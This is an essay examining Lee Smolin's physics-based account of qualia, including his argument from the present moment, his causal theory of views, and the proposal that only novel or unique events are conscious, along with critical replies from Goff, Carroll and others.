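# Lee Smolin's relational account of qualia and what it implies for machine consciousness

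## How Smolin came to treat qualia as part of physics, 1974 to 2013

Lee Smolin is a theoretical physicist at the Perimeter Institute in Canada and one of the founders of loop quantum gravity, an approach to reconciling quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. He has also proposed that qualia (singular "quale"), the felt qualities of experience such as what it is like to see red, are aspects of events and belong to the natural world alongside energy and charge. In 2020 he proposed that only events with no precedent or no copy are conscious. His 2020 paper does not discuss computers, but his theory has consequences for them because it ties consciousness to the physical history of events.

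Smolin addresses what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem, which asks why experience accompanies physical processes at all. Neuroscientists can describe synaptic potentials and neurotransmitters in detail without mentioning how anything feels. In *On the place of qualia in a relational universe*, Smolin (2020) introduces the problem with a passage from Leibniz, who imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive. If we could walk into it as into a mill, Leibniz argued, we would find pieces pushing against one another and nothing that explained a perception. He concluded that perception must reside in simple substances, since no arrangement of parts seemed able to produce it.

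One family of answers relies on a distinction between relational and intrinsic properties. A thing has a relational property only through its relations to other things, as a town has the property of lying north of Toronto. It has an intrinsic property in itself, whatever it is related to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* defines panpsychism as the doctrine that mind is a fundamental feature of the world and exists throughout it. The Russellian version, named after Bertrand Russell, adds that physicists describe only what matter does, and that experience is what matter is in itself. Such a view can be compatible with materialism. Strawson (2002), in *Real materialism*, defines materialism as the view that every real, concrete phenomenon is physical, so anyone who accepts that definition and believes experience is real has to count experience as physical.

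In 2020, Smolin wrote that the panpsychist view had long seemed to him the most plausible, and he cited "No matter, never mind, II", a paper he wrote as a student at Hampshire College in 1974. He was drawn to the view by a "neat trick". If qualia are the inner side of physical processes and have no effects of their own, they can be real without conflicting with laws that already account for every physical effect. He did not return to the subject at length until 2013, when he presented an argument about qualia at a workshop on panpsychism in Oslo, whose participants included Chalmers, Galen Strawson and Philip Goff. The argument appeared that November in an essay mostly about cosmology.

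### What relations leave out

In *Temporal naturalism*, Smolin (2013) calls himself a follower of Leibniz. He thinks that space and time consist of relations among events, which are the basic happenings in his physics. Some physicists go further and hope to describe everything by relations alone. In the causal set programme, for instance, events have no attributes except their causal relations to one another. Smolin calls this view relational purism and rejects it. He argues that an event may have properties that are not fixed by all its relations taken together.

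Smolin's first candidates for intrinsic properties of events are energy and momentum. In mechanics, each position coordinate x has a partner, the momentum p in the same direction, and the two satisfy the relation {x, p} = 1, under which momentum generates shifts in position. If space is absolute and uniform, shifting everything sideways changes nothing, and physicists can define momentum through that symmetry. Smolin denies that a relational space can have such a symmetry. A symmetry turns one state into a distinct state with exactly the same properties, and Leibniz's principle of the identity of the indiscernible forbids two such states. Without the symmetry, momentum can't be defined this way, so it can be intrinsic to events instead. He sees the same division between relational and intrinsic properties in Einstein's field equation, which has the curvature of spacetime (relational, for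 Smolin) on one side and energy and momentum on the other. He also points to models he built with the physicist Marina Cortês, in which causal links carry energy and momentum and a low-dimensional spacetime emerges. He writes that advocates of bare causal relations had obtained such a spacetime only in trivial cases.

Panpsychists usually divide nature into the structure that physicists study and an inner nature that physics omits. Smolin proposes to "cut the pie up differently", with causal relations and spacetime intervals on one side, and energy, momentum and qualia on the other.

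The physics supports only part of this scheme. Energy and momentum appear in the equations, but Smolin concedes that qualia seem not to. He calls a property "internal" if it plays no role in the laws of physics, and says that momentum is intrinsic but not internal, whereas qualia are intrinsic and appear to be internal too. (Two years later, in *Our Concept Of Nature*, Smolin (2015) calls qualia internal without that qualification.) The example of momentum therefore shows at most that a relational physics can include intrinsic properties. It gives no reason to think that experience is one of them. To support that claim, Smolin relies on the certainty that qualia exist and on an argument about time.

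### The argument from "now"

Smolin distinguishes two kinds of naturalism, the belief that the natural world is all there is. Timeless naturalists hold that what really exists is the whole history of the universe taken at once, and that the passing of moments is an illusion. Physicists call this picture the block universe. *Space time and the passage of time* (2012), which criticizes it, describes it as a fixed block of spacetime containing everything that has happened and will happen, in which no moment is special. Temporal naturalists, including Smolin, hold that everything real is real at a present moment, which is one of a succession of moments. On their view, the past was real and statements about it remain true or false, but there are not yet any facts about the future.

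He thinks physicists arrived at the timeless picture by overextending a good method. An experimenter studies a small system with a clock outside it, records its state at several times, and represents the record by a curve. The finished record no longer changes, so an unchanging curve can represent it. But the universe has no clock outside it and no experimenter to choose its initial state, so Smolin calls it a fallacy to apply the method to the whole universe and conclude that time is unreal. He had made the same case in *Time Reborn*, a popular book published that year. The physicist Steven Carlip, reviewing the book in Physics Today, admired its history of how physicists eliminated time from physics but found this diagnosis "far less persuasive". Even if Smolin is right, his argument removes one reason to believe in a block universe without giving a reason against it, which qualia are supposed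 to supply.

Smolin observes that every quale occurs at some moment, and that the person who has it knows, unconditionally and without further information, that it is happening now. To adapt his example, nobody has to check whether a chicken is standing in the road before knowing that they are seeing a brilliant red. In a block universe, however, "now" can pick out a moment only through a description of what else is happening. In Smolin's own case, "now" becomes the event at which a physicist named Lee Smolin sits at his dining room table while the clock reads 6 am and the calendar reads August 12, 2013. He calls this relational addressing. The address is contingent, because he might have stayed in bed, and then it would have picked out nothing.

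Smolin thinks general relativity makes the problem worse. Coordinates have no physical meaning in that theory, so a physicist who wants to refer to an event must describe it in enough detail to distinguish it from every other event in spacetime, and a different solution of the same equations may contain no event that fits. Smolin concludes that a timeless description leaves out something every conscious person knows, so timeless naturalists are wrong to think it covers all of reality.

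Smolin reports a reply available to eternalists, who hold that past, present and future are equally real. They can say that the block universe has temporal parts and that some of these parts have intrinsic qualities. For example, my seeing red on Tuesday is one such part, and redness is one of its intrinsic qualities. Smolin answers that this misses the point, because any reference to one of those parts must still be relational and contingent, and our knowledge of our own qualia is neither.

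The reply seems to confuse how one refers to an event with what the event is like. Smolin separates the two in his own physics. Elsewhere in the same essay he insists that events have no labels and can be singled out only by describing their place in the causal network, yet may have intrinsic energy and momentum. If an event that can be identified only by its relations can have intrinsic energy, it can also have an intrinsic quale, and an eternalist can say so as freely as Smolin can. That leaves only the argument's claim that a person's knowledge of "now" reveals a fact about nature beyond the quale itself.

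### Whether "now" works like "here"

That claim looks doubtful when the same reasoning is applied to the word "here". Someone who wakes in the dark in a strange building is certain of being here, even without knowing the address, and nothing they later learn about the building could make that false. Yet hardly anyone infers that one location in the universe has an objective hereness that maps omit. The certainty comes from the rule that "here" refers to wherever the speaker is. Philosophers call such words indexicals. If "now" is also an indexical, then each experience in the block universe occurs at a time its owner correctly calls "now", and none of those times need be objectively privileged. The word "I" raises a similar problem. I know unconditionally, and without describing myself, that I am the one having this experience, and by Smolin's reasoning that should show that nature contains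 a privileged person.

Such an account still has to explain why the present feels so different, a question the philosophers Jenann Ismael and Huw Price have worked on. In *Stubbornly persistent illusions*, they ask the reader to lay out yesterday as a comic book, with one static frame per moment, and then to consider today, which seems to be happening in real time. In *Passage Flow and the Logic of Temporal Perspectives*, Ismael explains experienced time through what she calls temporally embedded momentary perspectives, each a representation of time from one moment in a psychological history. On this view, yesterday and today feel different because of where a person is in time, much as the look of a landscape depends on where they stand.

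Smolin knew this line of work. He and Ismael spoke at the same Boston symposium in October 2013, and he calls such attempts impressively detailed. He objects that they assume the block universe contains local facts for experiences to correspond to, and he doubts that general relativity provides any. But he also grants that Newtonian physics and its observables are local in time, so a Newtonian block has plenty of local facts at every moment. It still has no privileged present, so the argument from "now" ought to count against it too. In that case, Smolin can appeal only to the privilege of the present, which is what is in dispute.

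He does consider a related complaint, that every moment was or will be present to the people living in it, so none is special. He answers that the special status of the present "is not transferable". He argues that we can assess it only from the present, that statements about the future have no truth value yet, and that we know past moments only through records. This defends temporal naturalism fairly well against a charge of contradiction, but it does not persuade anyone who has not already accepted the view.

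The "now" of experience also differs from the one Smolin wants, because experience presents a moment in one place, while his present extends across the universe. In relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. *Space and Time in Loop Quantum Gravity* (2018) takes an intermediate position. It replaces "now" with "here and now", which makes sense within a small enough region, and holds that losing a universal present does not make change an illusion. Smolin relies instead on shape dynamics, a reformulation of general relativity in which the size of distant objects becomes relative and a preferred simultaneity returns. Since its predictions match those of the standard version, he can fairly say that experiments do not rule out a universal present, but neither experiments nor anyone's experience of red favours one.

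None of this refutes him. "Now" does differ from "here", since people can return to a place but not to a moment, and places do not seem to pass. Smolin also asks why we experience history as a one-dimensional succession of moments if it exists all at once, which he calls the hard question of time. He admits that his own answer solves it "by definition", because he takes the world to be such a succession. The physicist Sean Carroll, responding to *Time Reborn* in *Time, Born Again*, saw no need for this remedy. He wrote that if we grant that the early universe had extremely low entropy, nothing known in physics, biology or psychology conflicts with the ordinary understanding of time. Smolin's argument seems to give people good reason to want a temporal world only if they believe that qualia are real and also take the passing of time exactly as it appears, because qualia alone can be real in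 a block universe too.

### Against a mathematical universe

In the same essay, Smolin also makes two separate arguments against the thesis that the universe is a mathematical object, which the physicist Max Tegmark has defended.

One argument is about time. If a mathematical object matched the world exactly, every property of the world would have a counterpart in that object. One property of the world is that it is always some moment, one of a succession. But whatever is true of a mathematical object is true timelessly, so this property has no counterpart and the match fails. An eternalist will reject the premise that it is always some moment, for the reasons already given. In slides for a Boston talk also titled "Temporal naturalism", Smolin (2013) adds that nature cannot match anything outside nature, because there is nothing outside it. This argument is quick, and a believer in the mathematical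 universe would say that the mathematical object is nature.

The other argument is about qualia and does not depend on any view of time. Smolin allows that a mathematical object may describe some class of observations very well. But the world cannot be that object, he says, because qualia are undeniably part of the world and mathematical objects are not qualia. He thinks people miss this because they slide from "the senses are unreliable guides to nature" to "sensations do not fit my picture of nature, so there are none", a move he calls the transcendental folly. This seems the better argument, provided one agrees that qualia exist and that structure alone does not amount to a feeling. It is also more modest, because two things can share a structure and differ in everything else. If the world has intrinsic qualities, it cannot be identical to a mathematical object, but it could still have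 the same structure as one.

Smolin's tenets of temporal naturalism also include the claims that persons have properties no computation can capture and that the brain is not a programmable digital computer. He gives no separate argument for either claim. The point about time hardly supports them, since a running computer exists in time just as a brain does.

### Two speculations

On the last page of his 2013 discussion of qualia, Smolin asks which physical features go with experience. He notes that panpsychists need not hold that every event has qualia, and suggests that something physical may distinguish the events that do. This counts against Murphy (2019), who reads Smolin's remarks about the "intrinsic essence" of brains as putting consciousness permanently beyond the reach of science.

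Smolin speculates that qualia belong to events without precedent, an idea that draws on quantum mechanics. Physicists use a quantum state to calculate the probabilities of the outcomes of measurements on a system. In a superposition, the state combines alternatives that a measurement would find only one at a time. Entangled systems share a single state, and the whole has properties that the properties of the parts do not determine. In 2012 Smolin had proposed the principle of precedence, under which a quantum system copies the outcome of a randomly chosen similar case from the past rather than obeying a timeless law. A truly new state therefore has nothing to copy. Large entangled states built in laboratories might be new in this sense, and their behaviour might depart from the usual predictions, which makes the principle testable.

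To support this idea, Smolin observes that people perform habitual actions unconsciously, and he wonders whether the same holds throughout nature and whether many novel events occur in brains. The analogy is weak, because a driver on a familiar road is repeating a pattern of behaviour, which tells us little about whether any quantum state in the driver's brain has occurred before. The idea also doesn't depend on the argument from "now". Calling an event unprecedented requires an order of earlier and later, which a block universe also has.

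Smolin's second speculation is that differences among qualia correspond to differences in energy. He points out that colours and tones both vary with energy. The correlation holds for light of a single frequency, since a photon of blue light carries more energy than one of red. But a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow. If colour experience corresponds to an energy, it would therefore have to be the energy of something in the brain, and in 2013 Smolin did not say what.

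*The Singular Universe*, which Smolin wrote with the philosopher Roberto Mangabeira Unger, kept a short chapter on the philosophy of mind, including both speculations. Smolin was slow to go further. When Hunt asked him in June 2019 whether consciousness might be fundamental, he answered that he had no conclusions yet worth publishing (Hunt, 2019, *A conversation with Lee Smolin about his new book "Einstein's Unfinished Revolution"*). He had cut an epilogue on qualia and consciousness from an early draft of *Einstein's Unfinished Revolution* because he thought it premature.

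## The 2020 proposal that only new or unique events are conscious

In the 2020 paper, Smolin says he addresses the hard problem but does not solve it. He aims at what he calls the "next hardest problem", which is to find the physical correlates of consciousness (the events, states or processes that correspond to conscious experiences) and to explain features of experience by the structure of those correlates. He says he has not solved this problem either, and that any particular proposal made now, including his own, will probably turn out to be wrong.

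Neuroscientists look for neural correlates of consciousness, the patterns of brain activity that accompany experience. Smolin thinks such a pattern can correspond to an experience only because it contains physical events of the right kind, so he needs a rule, stated in purely physical terms, that separates those events from all others.

### Why not everything

By 2020 Smolin thought that the universality of panpsychism was a problem. A brain runs many processes at once, but its owner feels very few of them, which is hard to explain if every physical process has a felt side. A panpsychist can reply that something other than the person feels the rest. Smolin says this reply commits panpsychists to a whole universe of experience cut off from ours, and that they must then explain what cuts it off. The objection is fair but doesn't refute panpsychism, and anyone who restricts panpsychism must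 also draw a boundary. Smolin's precedent for drawing one is integrated information theory, whose proponents use a single physical quantity to measure how conscious a system is.

Smolin also lists features of experience that a good rule should explain. Qualia always come bundled into a scene, which has a point of view shaped by the person's beliefs and intentions. The scene spans a short time, a "thick" present, and each brain seems to have only one scene at a time. He also asks why the mind seems structured so differently from the brain, why sight and sound feel so different when the neurons behind them are similar, and why colours and tones fall along a scale while smells do not.

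### A universe made of views

His rule depends on the causal theory of views, which starts from events and does not treat space as fundamental. Each new event has a set number of parent events, which pass energy and momentum to it, conserving the totals. An event can have only a limited number of children. It belongs to the present until it has had them all, and then it belongs to the past.

The view of an event is the information it receives from its parents. Smolin pictures it as a sphere around the event, which he calls the event's sky. Each parent appears on the sphere as a dot, whose position gives the direction from which momentum arrives and whose label gives the energy. Since the events and their causal links can be reconstructed from the skies, he concludes that views are all that fundamentally exists.

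Without space, physicists can't say that two events interact because they are close together. Smolin replaces closeness with similarity, measured by a difference D between two views. In *The dynamics of difference* (2019), he computes D by rotating one view's sphere against the other's and pairing off the dots until the two match as well as possible, then adding up the squares of the remaining gaps. If D is close to zero, the two views are almost the same.

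Neighbouring events usually have similar skies, so similarity mostly agrees with ordinary distance. But a simple event, with few dots, will have near copies scattered across the universe, and Smolin proposes that these interact however far apart they are. He derives quantum mechanics from this. The quantum state of a water molecule on his cat's whisker, for instance, summarises a real collection of water molecules in similar conditions elsewhere. A cat or a clock has no near copies, so it has no quantum state and is never in a superposition. The derivation is still limited, because the equation Smolin reached in 2019 has no term for potential energy. It describes freely moving particles, with interactions left to the events where particles meet.

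Two views count as near copies if D is less than a small number, ε. Smolin calls this cutoff arbitrary, which hardly matters when it only determines whether an approximation holds, but matters more when consciousness depends on it.

Finally, the theory has a drive towards diversity. Smolin measures diversity by a quantity called variety. In the 2019 paper he defines it as

V = [1 / N(N − 1)] × Σ D(I, J),

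where N is the number of events and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different events. Variety is therefore the average difference between views. Potential energy is proportional to minus V, so lower energy means more diversity, and two identical views should never occur.

The formula in the 2020 paper has 1/D where the 2019 formula has D. Its sum gets larger as views become more alike, although Smolin describes variety in the same paper as a measure of diversity. With the minus sign, it would also make similar views attract, whereas he says they repel. In *Views, variety and celestial spheres* (2022), he again describes variety as the sum of the differences, so the 2020 formula looks like a mistake. He may have wanted the repulsion to be strongest between the most similar views, as he writes in the 2020 paper. A sum of 1/D would do that with the opposite sign. The 2019 formula doesn't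 do it by itself, because a given increase in D adds the same amount to V whatever the initial value of D.

An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose the present contains four events, P, Q, R and S, with these differences between their views:

| | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Q | | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| R | | | 0.85 |

If ε is 0.1, P and Q are near copies of each other, while R and S are unique. The variety is 0.495. If the view of Q changes until it differs from that of P by 0.12, and nothing else changes, all four views become unique and the variety rises to 0.512. The value given by the formula printed in 2020 would instead fall from 4.17 to 1.57. If ε is set at 0.2 for the original table, only R is unique. S now counts as a near copy of P and Q solely because a different threshold was chosen.

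### The five hypotheses

Smolin credits the computer scientist Jaron Lanier with convincing him that there are no isolated qualia, so nobody experiences a shade of red and nothing else. His first hypothesis is that each conscious perception of a whole scene corresponds to the view of one event or of one law-bound set, a group of events that counts as a single whole under physical law. His main example of such a set is an entangled state. Every event has several parents, so its view has several elements, which is meant to explain why qualia come in bundles. A view is always from some event, which gives the scene an owner. A law-bound set can contain several events, so its moment can be thick.

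The second hypothesis is that common events, whose views have many near copies, obey ordinary quantum mechanics and are not conscious. The third is that only unique events, or unique law-bound sets, are correlates of conscious perceptions. In the example with ε at 0.1, R and S could be conscious, but P and Q could not. Smolin's answer to the question about unfelt brain activity is that most of it consists of events that have copies.

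The fourth hypothesis concerns systems nested inside one another. Quarks make up protons, protons and neutrons make up nuclei, and so on through atoms and molecules. The number of near copies falls at each step until it reaches zero. Smolin calls the first level with no near copies the top level, and proposes that only views at that level are conscious. This rules out the atoms in a brain, and also larger combinations such as a brain plus a chair.

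Smolin says that the first four hypotheses explain why each of us has a single self. This seems too strong, because the rule picks out the smallest unique systems, and a brain might contain millions of those side by side. Each could have its own experience, and nothing in the fourth hypothesis combines them or selects just one. Smolin notes in a footnote that a solution may need some further property, like entanglement, that extends to the top level.

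Smolin's fifth hypothesis revives the 2013 speculation that within one sense, such as sight or hearing, different qualia correspond to different energies. It adds a comparison between a view and a sky. A view is a sphere of directions marked with energies, and a visual scene is part of a sphere filled with colours. The comparison fails because the parents of an event in the visual cortex are other events in the brain, so its sky would record energy arriving from nearby molecules, not from the hills in front of the person's eyes. Smolin does not explain how such a sky could come to look like the hills. The hypothesis might account for the scale of tones, but it leaves open why a tone feels so different from a colour. Views also don't obviously explain the influence of beliefs and intentions, since a view contains only what an event receives and Smolin's own list describes perception as an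 active probing of the world.

### Precedents and new events

The same paper offers a second way to identify conscious events, based on the principle of precedence. Under this principle, a quantum system copies the outcome of a randomly chosen past case. In *Precedence and freedom in quantum physics* (2012), Smolin counts as precedents only measurements of the same kind on systems prepared in the same way.

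Suppose there have been 1,000 such measurements, of which 700 came out "up" and 300 "down". The next one has a 0.7 chance of "up", just as if a law had fixed those odds. If it comes out "up", 701 of the 1,001 precedents are now "up", so the odds hardly change. When there are no precedents, the past doesn't determine the outcome, apart from limits such as the conservation of energy.

The principle has a problem when a measurement has only a few precedents. If the first outcome is "up", it is the only precedent for the second measurement, which must then also come out "up", and so must every later one. Smolin saw this and restricted the principle to cases with many precedents. For the early cases, he mentions a suggestion by the physicist Markus Müller that nature follows the simplest rule that fits the first few results, but he does not develop it.

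He does estimate how many precedents a law needs. A system with N distinguishable outcomes takes N² − 1 numbers to describe statistically, which is 3 for a single two-state particle and 1,048,575 for ten such particles, where N is 1,024. A large entangled system could therefore go a long time without settled odds. The principle also requires a strong assumption about nature. According to *The Autodidactic Universe* (2021), by Smolin and six colleagues, each quantum process must have access to the whole collection of past processes with the same starting state and evolution.

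In 2020 Smolin used this idea to write alternative versions of his second and third hypotheses. In these versions, routine events, which have many near precedents, follow ordinary quantum mechanics and have no experience, and only novel events, which have no near precedent in their causal past, are conscious. He suggests that experience consists of the moments when the universe has some freedom over what happens next, and wonders whether brains evolved to use that freedom. Freedom here means that no precedent determines the outcome, but that gives no reason to suppose that anything feels or chooses it.

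### A twin in another galaxy

Smolin often treats uniqueness and novelty together, and in places he uses "novel" for both, but an event can have one property without the other. Suppose an event in Maria's brain has a view unlike any in its causal past, while an event now taking place in a distant galaxy happens to have almost the same view. Maria's event is novel, because the distant one does not lie in its past, but it isn't unique. She is therefore conscious if the criterion is novelty but not if it is uniqueness. Under the uniqueness criterion, she would have been conscious had the distant event been slightly different, even with the same brain and the same history. A view can also be unique but not novel, if it occurred once long ago and has no other copy today.

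It is hard to believe that Maria's experience could depend on a stranger in another galaxy. Smolin has a partial defence, since near copies in his theory act on each other across any distance, so the twin would make some physical difference to Maria's brain. But unless that difference were measurable, no examination of Maria could show whether she was conscious.

Novelty also seems the better choice because it depends only on an event's causal past, and in relativity all observers agree on what that contains. Uniqueness depends on a comparison with everything in the present universe, which requires a present that extends everywhere. Smolin appears to prefer novelty too. The paper's abstract mentions only novelty, as does *Consciousness in the causal theory of views*, the summary of a research project for which the Foundational Questions Institute gave him a grant.

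Smolin notes that unprecedented events were presumably common near the beginning of the universe, when even simple things were happening for the first time, and that as the universe ages, events must be more and more complex to be new. If so, one strange consequence, which he does not discuss, is that the first hydrogen atom may have been conscious although no later one is.

### What would have to be true of a brain

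To apply either rule to a brain, Smolin needs to explain how the views of many events combine into one. He admits that this part of the theory is not fully worked out. The 2019 formula for D compares only events with equal numbers of parents. The 2022 paper removes that restriction but still compares one event with another, while a thought presumably involves many events.

Smolin also needs something to hold the events together. Any brain has countless details that no other brain shares, so uniqueness is easy to achieve, but a unique collection of separate events is not a law-bound set. His main example of a law-bound set is an entangled state. This makes his requirements hard to reconcile, because a system large enough to have no copies no longer has an ordinary quantum state, yet it needs something like entanglement to count as one thing.

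Contact with a warm, wet environment also normally destroys entanglement very quickly, and Smolin concedes that large sets of entangled particles in the brain seem like "pure fantasy". His one concrete lead is the physicist Matthew Fisher's 2015 suggestion about the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, which have a property called spin that couples only weakly to their surroundings. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (Adams and Petruccione, 2025) describes Fisher's mechanism. An enzyme splits a molecule called pyrophosphate into two phosphates whose phosphorus spins are entangled. The phosphates join with calcium to form clusters called Posner molecules, each with nine calcium atoms and six phosphates. The calcium and oxygen around the phosphorus have no nuclear spin, so they shield it. If two neurons take up entangled clusters, the spins affect how the clusters bind and break apart,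 and therefore when they release calcium. Calcium triggers the release of neurotransmitters, so the two neurons could fire in a correlated way.

Smolin looks instead in the membranes of neurons, whose molecules have phosphate heads. This loses much of the benefit of Fisher's idea. Fisher wanted the phosphorus inside a cluster because hydrogen nuclei have spin and disturb their neighbours. But a membrane has hydrogen in the water on both sides and in the long tails of its molecules.

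Later calculations have mostly counted against Fisher's own version. He estimated that the spins might stay coherent for up to 21 days. Adams and Petruccione report that a later estimate was just over half an hour, and that in a more recent one, entanglement between two clusters decays in less than a second. That could still be long enough to affect a neuron. But simulations suggest that the clusters lack the symmetry Fisher relied on, and Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, add that splitting pyrophosphate seems to produce entanglement inefficiently. They rank the proposal among the most speculative in quantum biology. To change that, they say, experimenters would have to detect the clusters in living tissue, measure how long the spins stay coherent there, and show that the spins are correlated in a way no classical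 mixture could be.

So far experimenters have mostly tested the idea indirectly, by swapping isotopes, which are versions of an element that differ in mass and often in nuclear spin. Lithium gives the most encouraging results. *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity* (Delacour, Deline and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which lithium-6 and lithium-7 had different effects on rats. In one, only lithium-6 counteracted the hyperactivity caused by ketamine. The two isotopes also change how much calcium the mitochondria of mouse brains can store. In *Evidence for a possible quantum effect* (2025), Straub, Patel and colleagues, whose team includes Fisher, found a difference between the isotopes in solution, which Adams and Petruccione count as support for the hypothesis. But Delacour and colleagues say that nobody has identified the mechanism, which may be classical, or tested whether these changes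 alter signalling in living neurons.

In *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Ma and Wang (2026) describe an experiment on anaesthetised mice that counts against Fisher's proposal. Removing calcium from the fluid around the brain deepened the anaesthesia. Putting calcium back reversed the effect, with no significant difference between calcium-43, which has nuclear spin, and calcium-40, which has none. Ma and Wang also point out that ordinary pharmacology, or reactions involving electron spins, could explain the lithium results. Nobody has directly observed entanglement between nuclear spins in a Posner molecule, in a test tube or in an animal.

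Even if Fisher were completely right, Smolin would need much more. A Posner molecule has only six phosphorus nuclei, and if these clusters exist in brains at all, there must be enormous numbers of them, and there must have been for as long as brains have existed. An entangled pair would therefore be very routine. To produce something unprecedented, a brain would have to entangle many clusters and keep them entangled, and Smolin doesn't say how many clusters this would take or how neurons could do it.

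## The 2021 revision and the response of philosophers

Panpsychism first attracted Smolin because it let qualia be real without having any effects, but in 2021 he abandoned this view. In *Physics, time and qualia*, Cortês, Smolin and Verde (2021) argued that qualia must affect what happens, and that the laws of physics will have to change to allow this. Their paper appeared in an issue of the Journal of Consciousness Studies devoted to *Galileo's Error*, Philip Goff's book in defence of panpsychism. Goff replied to nearly all the contributors, who also included the physicists Sean Carroll and Carlo Rovelli.

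### Why qualia would need effects

If the laws of physics and the present state of an animal's particles determine everything the animal will do, its experiences have no effect on what it does. Philosophers call such experiences epiphenomenal. Cortês and colleagues ask why evolution would have produced them, since a zombie, a creature that behaves exactly as we do but feels nothing, would survive just as well. In a footnote they thank Carroll for a remark that changed their minds on the issue.

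Cortês and colleagues compare experience to haemoglobin. Physics explains why the molecule is stable, but biologists have to add that it carries oxygen, and so helped the animals that made it, to explain why there is so much of it. They expect experience to have a similar explanation. They note that trained attention underlies the skills of athletes, musicians and hunters.

Haemoglobin also shows what is wrong with the argument. Its red colour does nothing to carry oxygen, yet is as widespread as the molecule because the two come together. Experience could come with certain brain processes in the same way. The athlete's skill shows that attention is useful, but not that the feeling adds anything to the brain activity behind it. In the nineteenth century William James made a stronger argument, which Cortês and colleagues do not use. He argued from how well feelings fit circumstances. Injuries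 hurt and food is pleasant, which would be a coincidence if feelings had no effects for selection to work on.

### Two modes of physics

They conclude that the known laws are incomplete, but they confine the new physics to one part of quantum mechanics. They use "Mode I" for the smooth evolution of a quantum state under the Schrödinger equation, which usually leaves a system indefinite between several outcomes. Mode II is everything else, including how one outcome becomes definite and with what probability. Before a measurement, for example, a particle's spin may be neither up nor down. It evolves under Mode I until a detector registers "up", which is a Mode II process. They now define an event as a process in which something indefinite becomes definite.

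They expect to find the physical correlates of consciousness in Mode II, partly because experience is always definite and nobody sees a superposition. However, definiteness does not distinguish perceptions from ordinary objects, since nobody finds a printed number in a superposition either. They add that earlier quantum theories of consciousness, from Eugene Wigner's to one by Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen, also place the correlates there. This is weak support, because those theories are speculative too.

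Mode II events happen everywhere, so Smolin and his co-authors still need a rule for picking out the conscious ones. They keep novelty and drop uniqueness, so Maria's experience no longer depends on whether a twin exists in another galaxy. They also rely less on physics to explain why a conscious moment has some duration. In 2020 Smolin explained this with law-bound sets. He and his co-authors now attribute it to the way the brain organises perception, noting that people can mistake the order of two sounds heard within about half a second of each other.

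They appeal again to the identity of the indiscernible to show that some events escape deterministic law. No two events can have both the same causal past and the same causal future, so two events with the same past must have different futures, which no deterministic law allows. But this argument works only if some past occurs twice. A deterministic world in which no past ever repeats would also satisfy Leibniz's principle. They also concede that fixed probabilities might govern the different futures, so the argument does not establish that any event is free of all law.

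They suggest that the new effect could act on large molecules, whose atoms are routine but whose overall state may be new. It might favour one way of folding a protein over another, and it would have to be weak enough to have gone unnoticed. They describe this as freedom in choosing the operator that governs the molecule's quantum evolution. But their own definition places that evolution in Mode I, so it is unclear which mode contains the freedom.

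### Whether an undetermined event chooses or feels anything

Cortês and colleagues write that unprecedented events "must choose their next steps" and that we experience this creativity as awareness. But physicists already recognise events that the past does not fix. Standard quantum mechanics gives a uranium atom a certain probability of decaying in the next hour, and hardly anyone thinks the atom chooses when to decay. The free events that Cortês and colleagues describe also lack fixed probabilities, which removes a constraint without adding any control. When someone chooses soup over salad, the choice reflects their hunger, memories and tastes. These reasons all come from the past, so to the extent that the past leaves the outcome open, the person's reasons leave it open too.

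This also causes trouble for the evolutionary explanation. The authors suggest that brains evolved to exploit new states because the freedom to choose a small part of the future would help an animal. But natural selection favours traits that help repeatedly. A brain that produced new states would have an advantage only if those states tended to be useful, and such a tendency would be a statistical law. The authors define free events as those that follow no law, even a statistical one. Unpredictability alone can sometimes be useful, for instance to a hare dodging a fox, but ordinary noise in the nervous system could provide it.

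The authors allow for experience to have physical effects, but they haven't shown that it does. Suppose an unprecedented event in Maria's brain settles how a protein folds, and at that moment she sees red. If qualia have effects, the redness should help to determine the fold. The authors do not explain how it could, and they associate qualia with the outputs of the process that makes things definite, which suggests that the feeling accompanies the result and does not produce it. We can therefore imagine a zombie Maria, whose brain contains events that are just as free but who feels nothing.

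They also conjecture that qualia signal the recognition of novel situations, which they take to be the brain's main function. This uses "novel" in a different sense. A fire alarm surprises someone who is asleep, even though alarms have rung countless times before, while an unprecedented arrangement of molecules could occur unnoticed in a person's liver. Experience also continues after a situation becomes familiar, as when a toothache still hurts on its third day. The authors themselves mention that someone reading is dimly aware of birdsong before paying attention to it.

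### Whether experience already does the work

In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff (2021) objects that Cortês and colleagues misread Russellian panpsychism as the view that experience takes no part in the dynamics of matter. He says Russellian panpsychists believe that mass, spin and charge are themselves very simple forms of experience, so whatever an electron's charge does, experience does. He compares doing physics to playing chess without knowing what the pieces are made of.

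This seems right as an account of the view, and it answers the complaint that experience does nothing. But Cortês and colleagues wanted a way for creatures with qualia to behave differently from creatures without them, and it doesn't provide one. Carroll's November 2021 blog post, *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, illustrates the difference with two tables, one wooden and one iron, each holding up a coffee cup. The iron does hold up its cup, but wood would do the same, so the fact that the table is iron does not explain why the cup stays up.

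Goff had compared experience to the hardware that runs a computer's software. In *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021), he replies that hardware still does something even if other hardware could run the same program, and that nobody could reasonably want a larger causal role for consciousness. He and Carroll can both be right. If charge is a form of experience, then experience has effects. But if matter with some other inner nature would behave identically, natural selection can't explain why matter has the inner nature it does, or why injuries hurt. Goff doesn't need selection to explain why experience exists, since on his view it existed before life began, but he still needs to explain why human feelings suit human needs.

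### Whether physics has to change

In their introduction to *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, Goff and Moran observe that Carroll agrees with Cortês and colleagues that treating consciousness as a fundamental feature of reality requires rewriting current physics. Cortês and colleagues set about rewriting it, whereas Carroll concludes that consciousness isn't fundamental. He thinks it is weakly emergent, meaning that calling someone conscious is a higher-level way of describing what their particles are doing, much like calling a collection of atoms a table.

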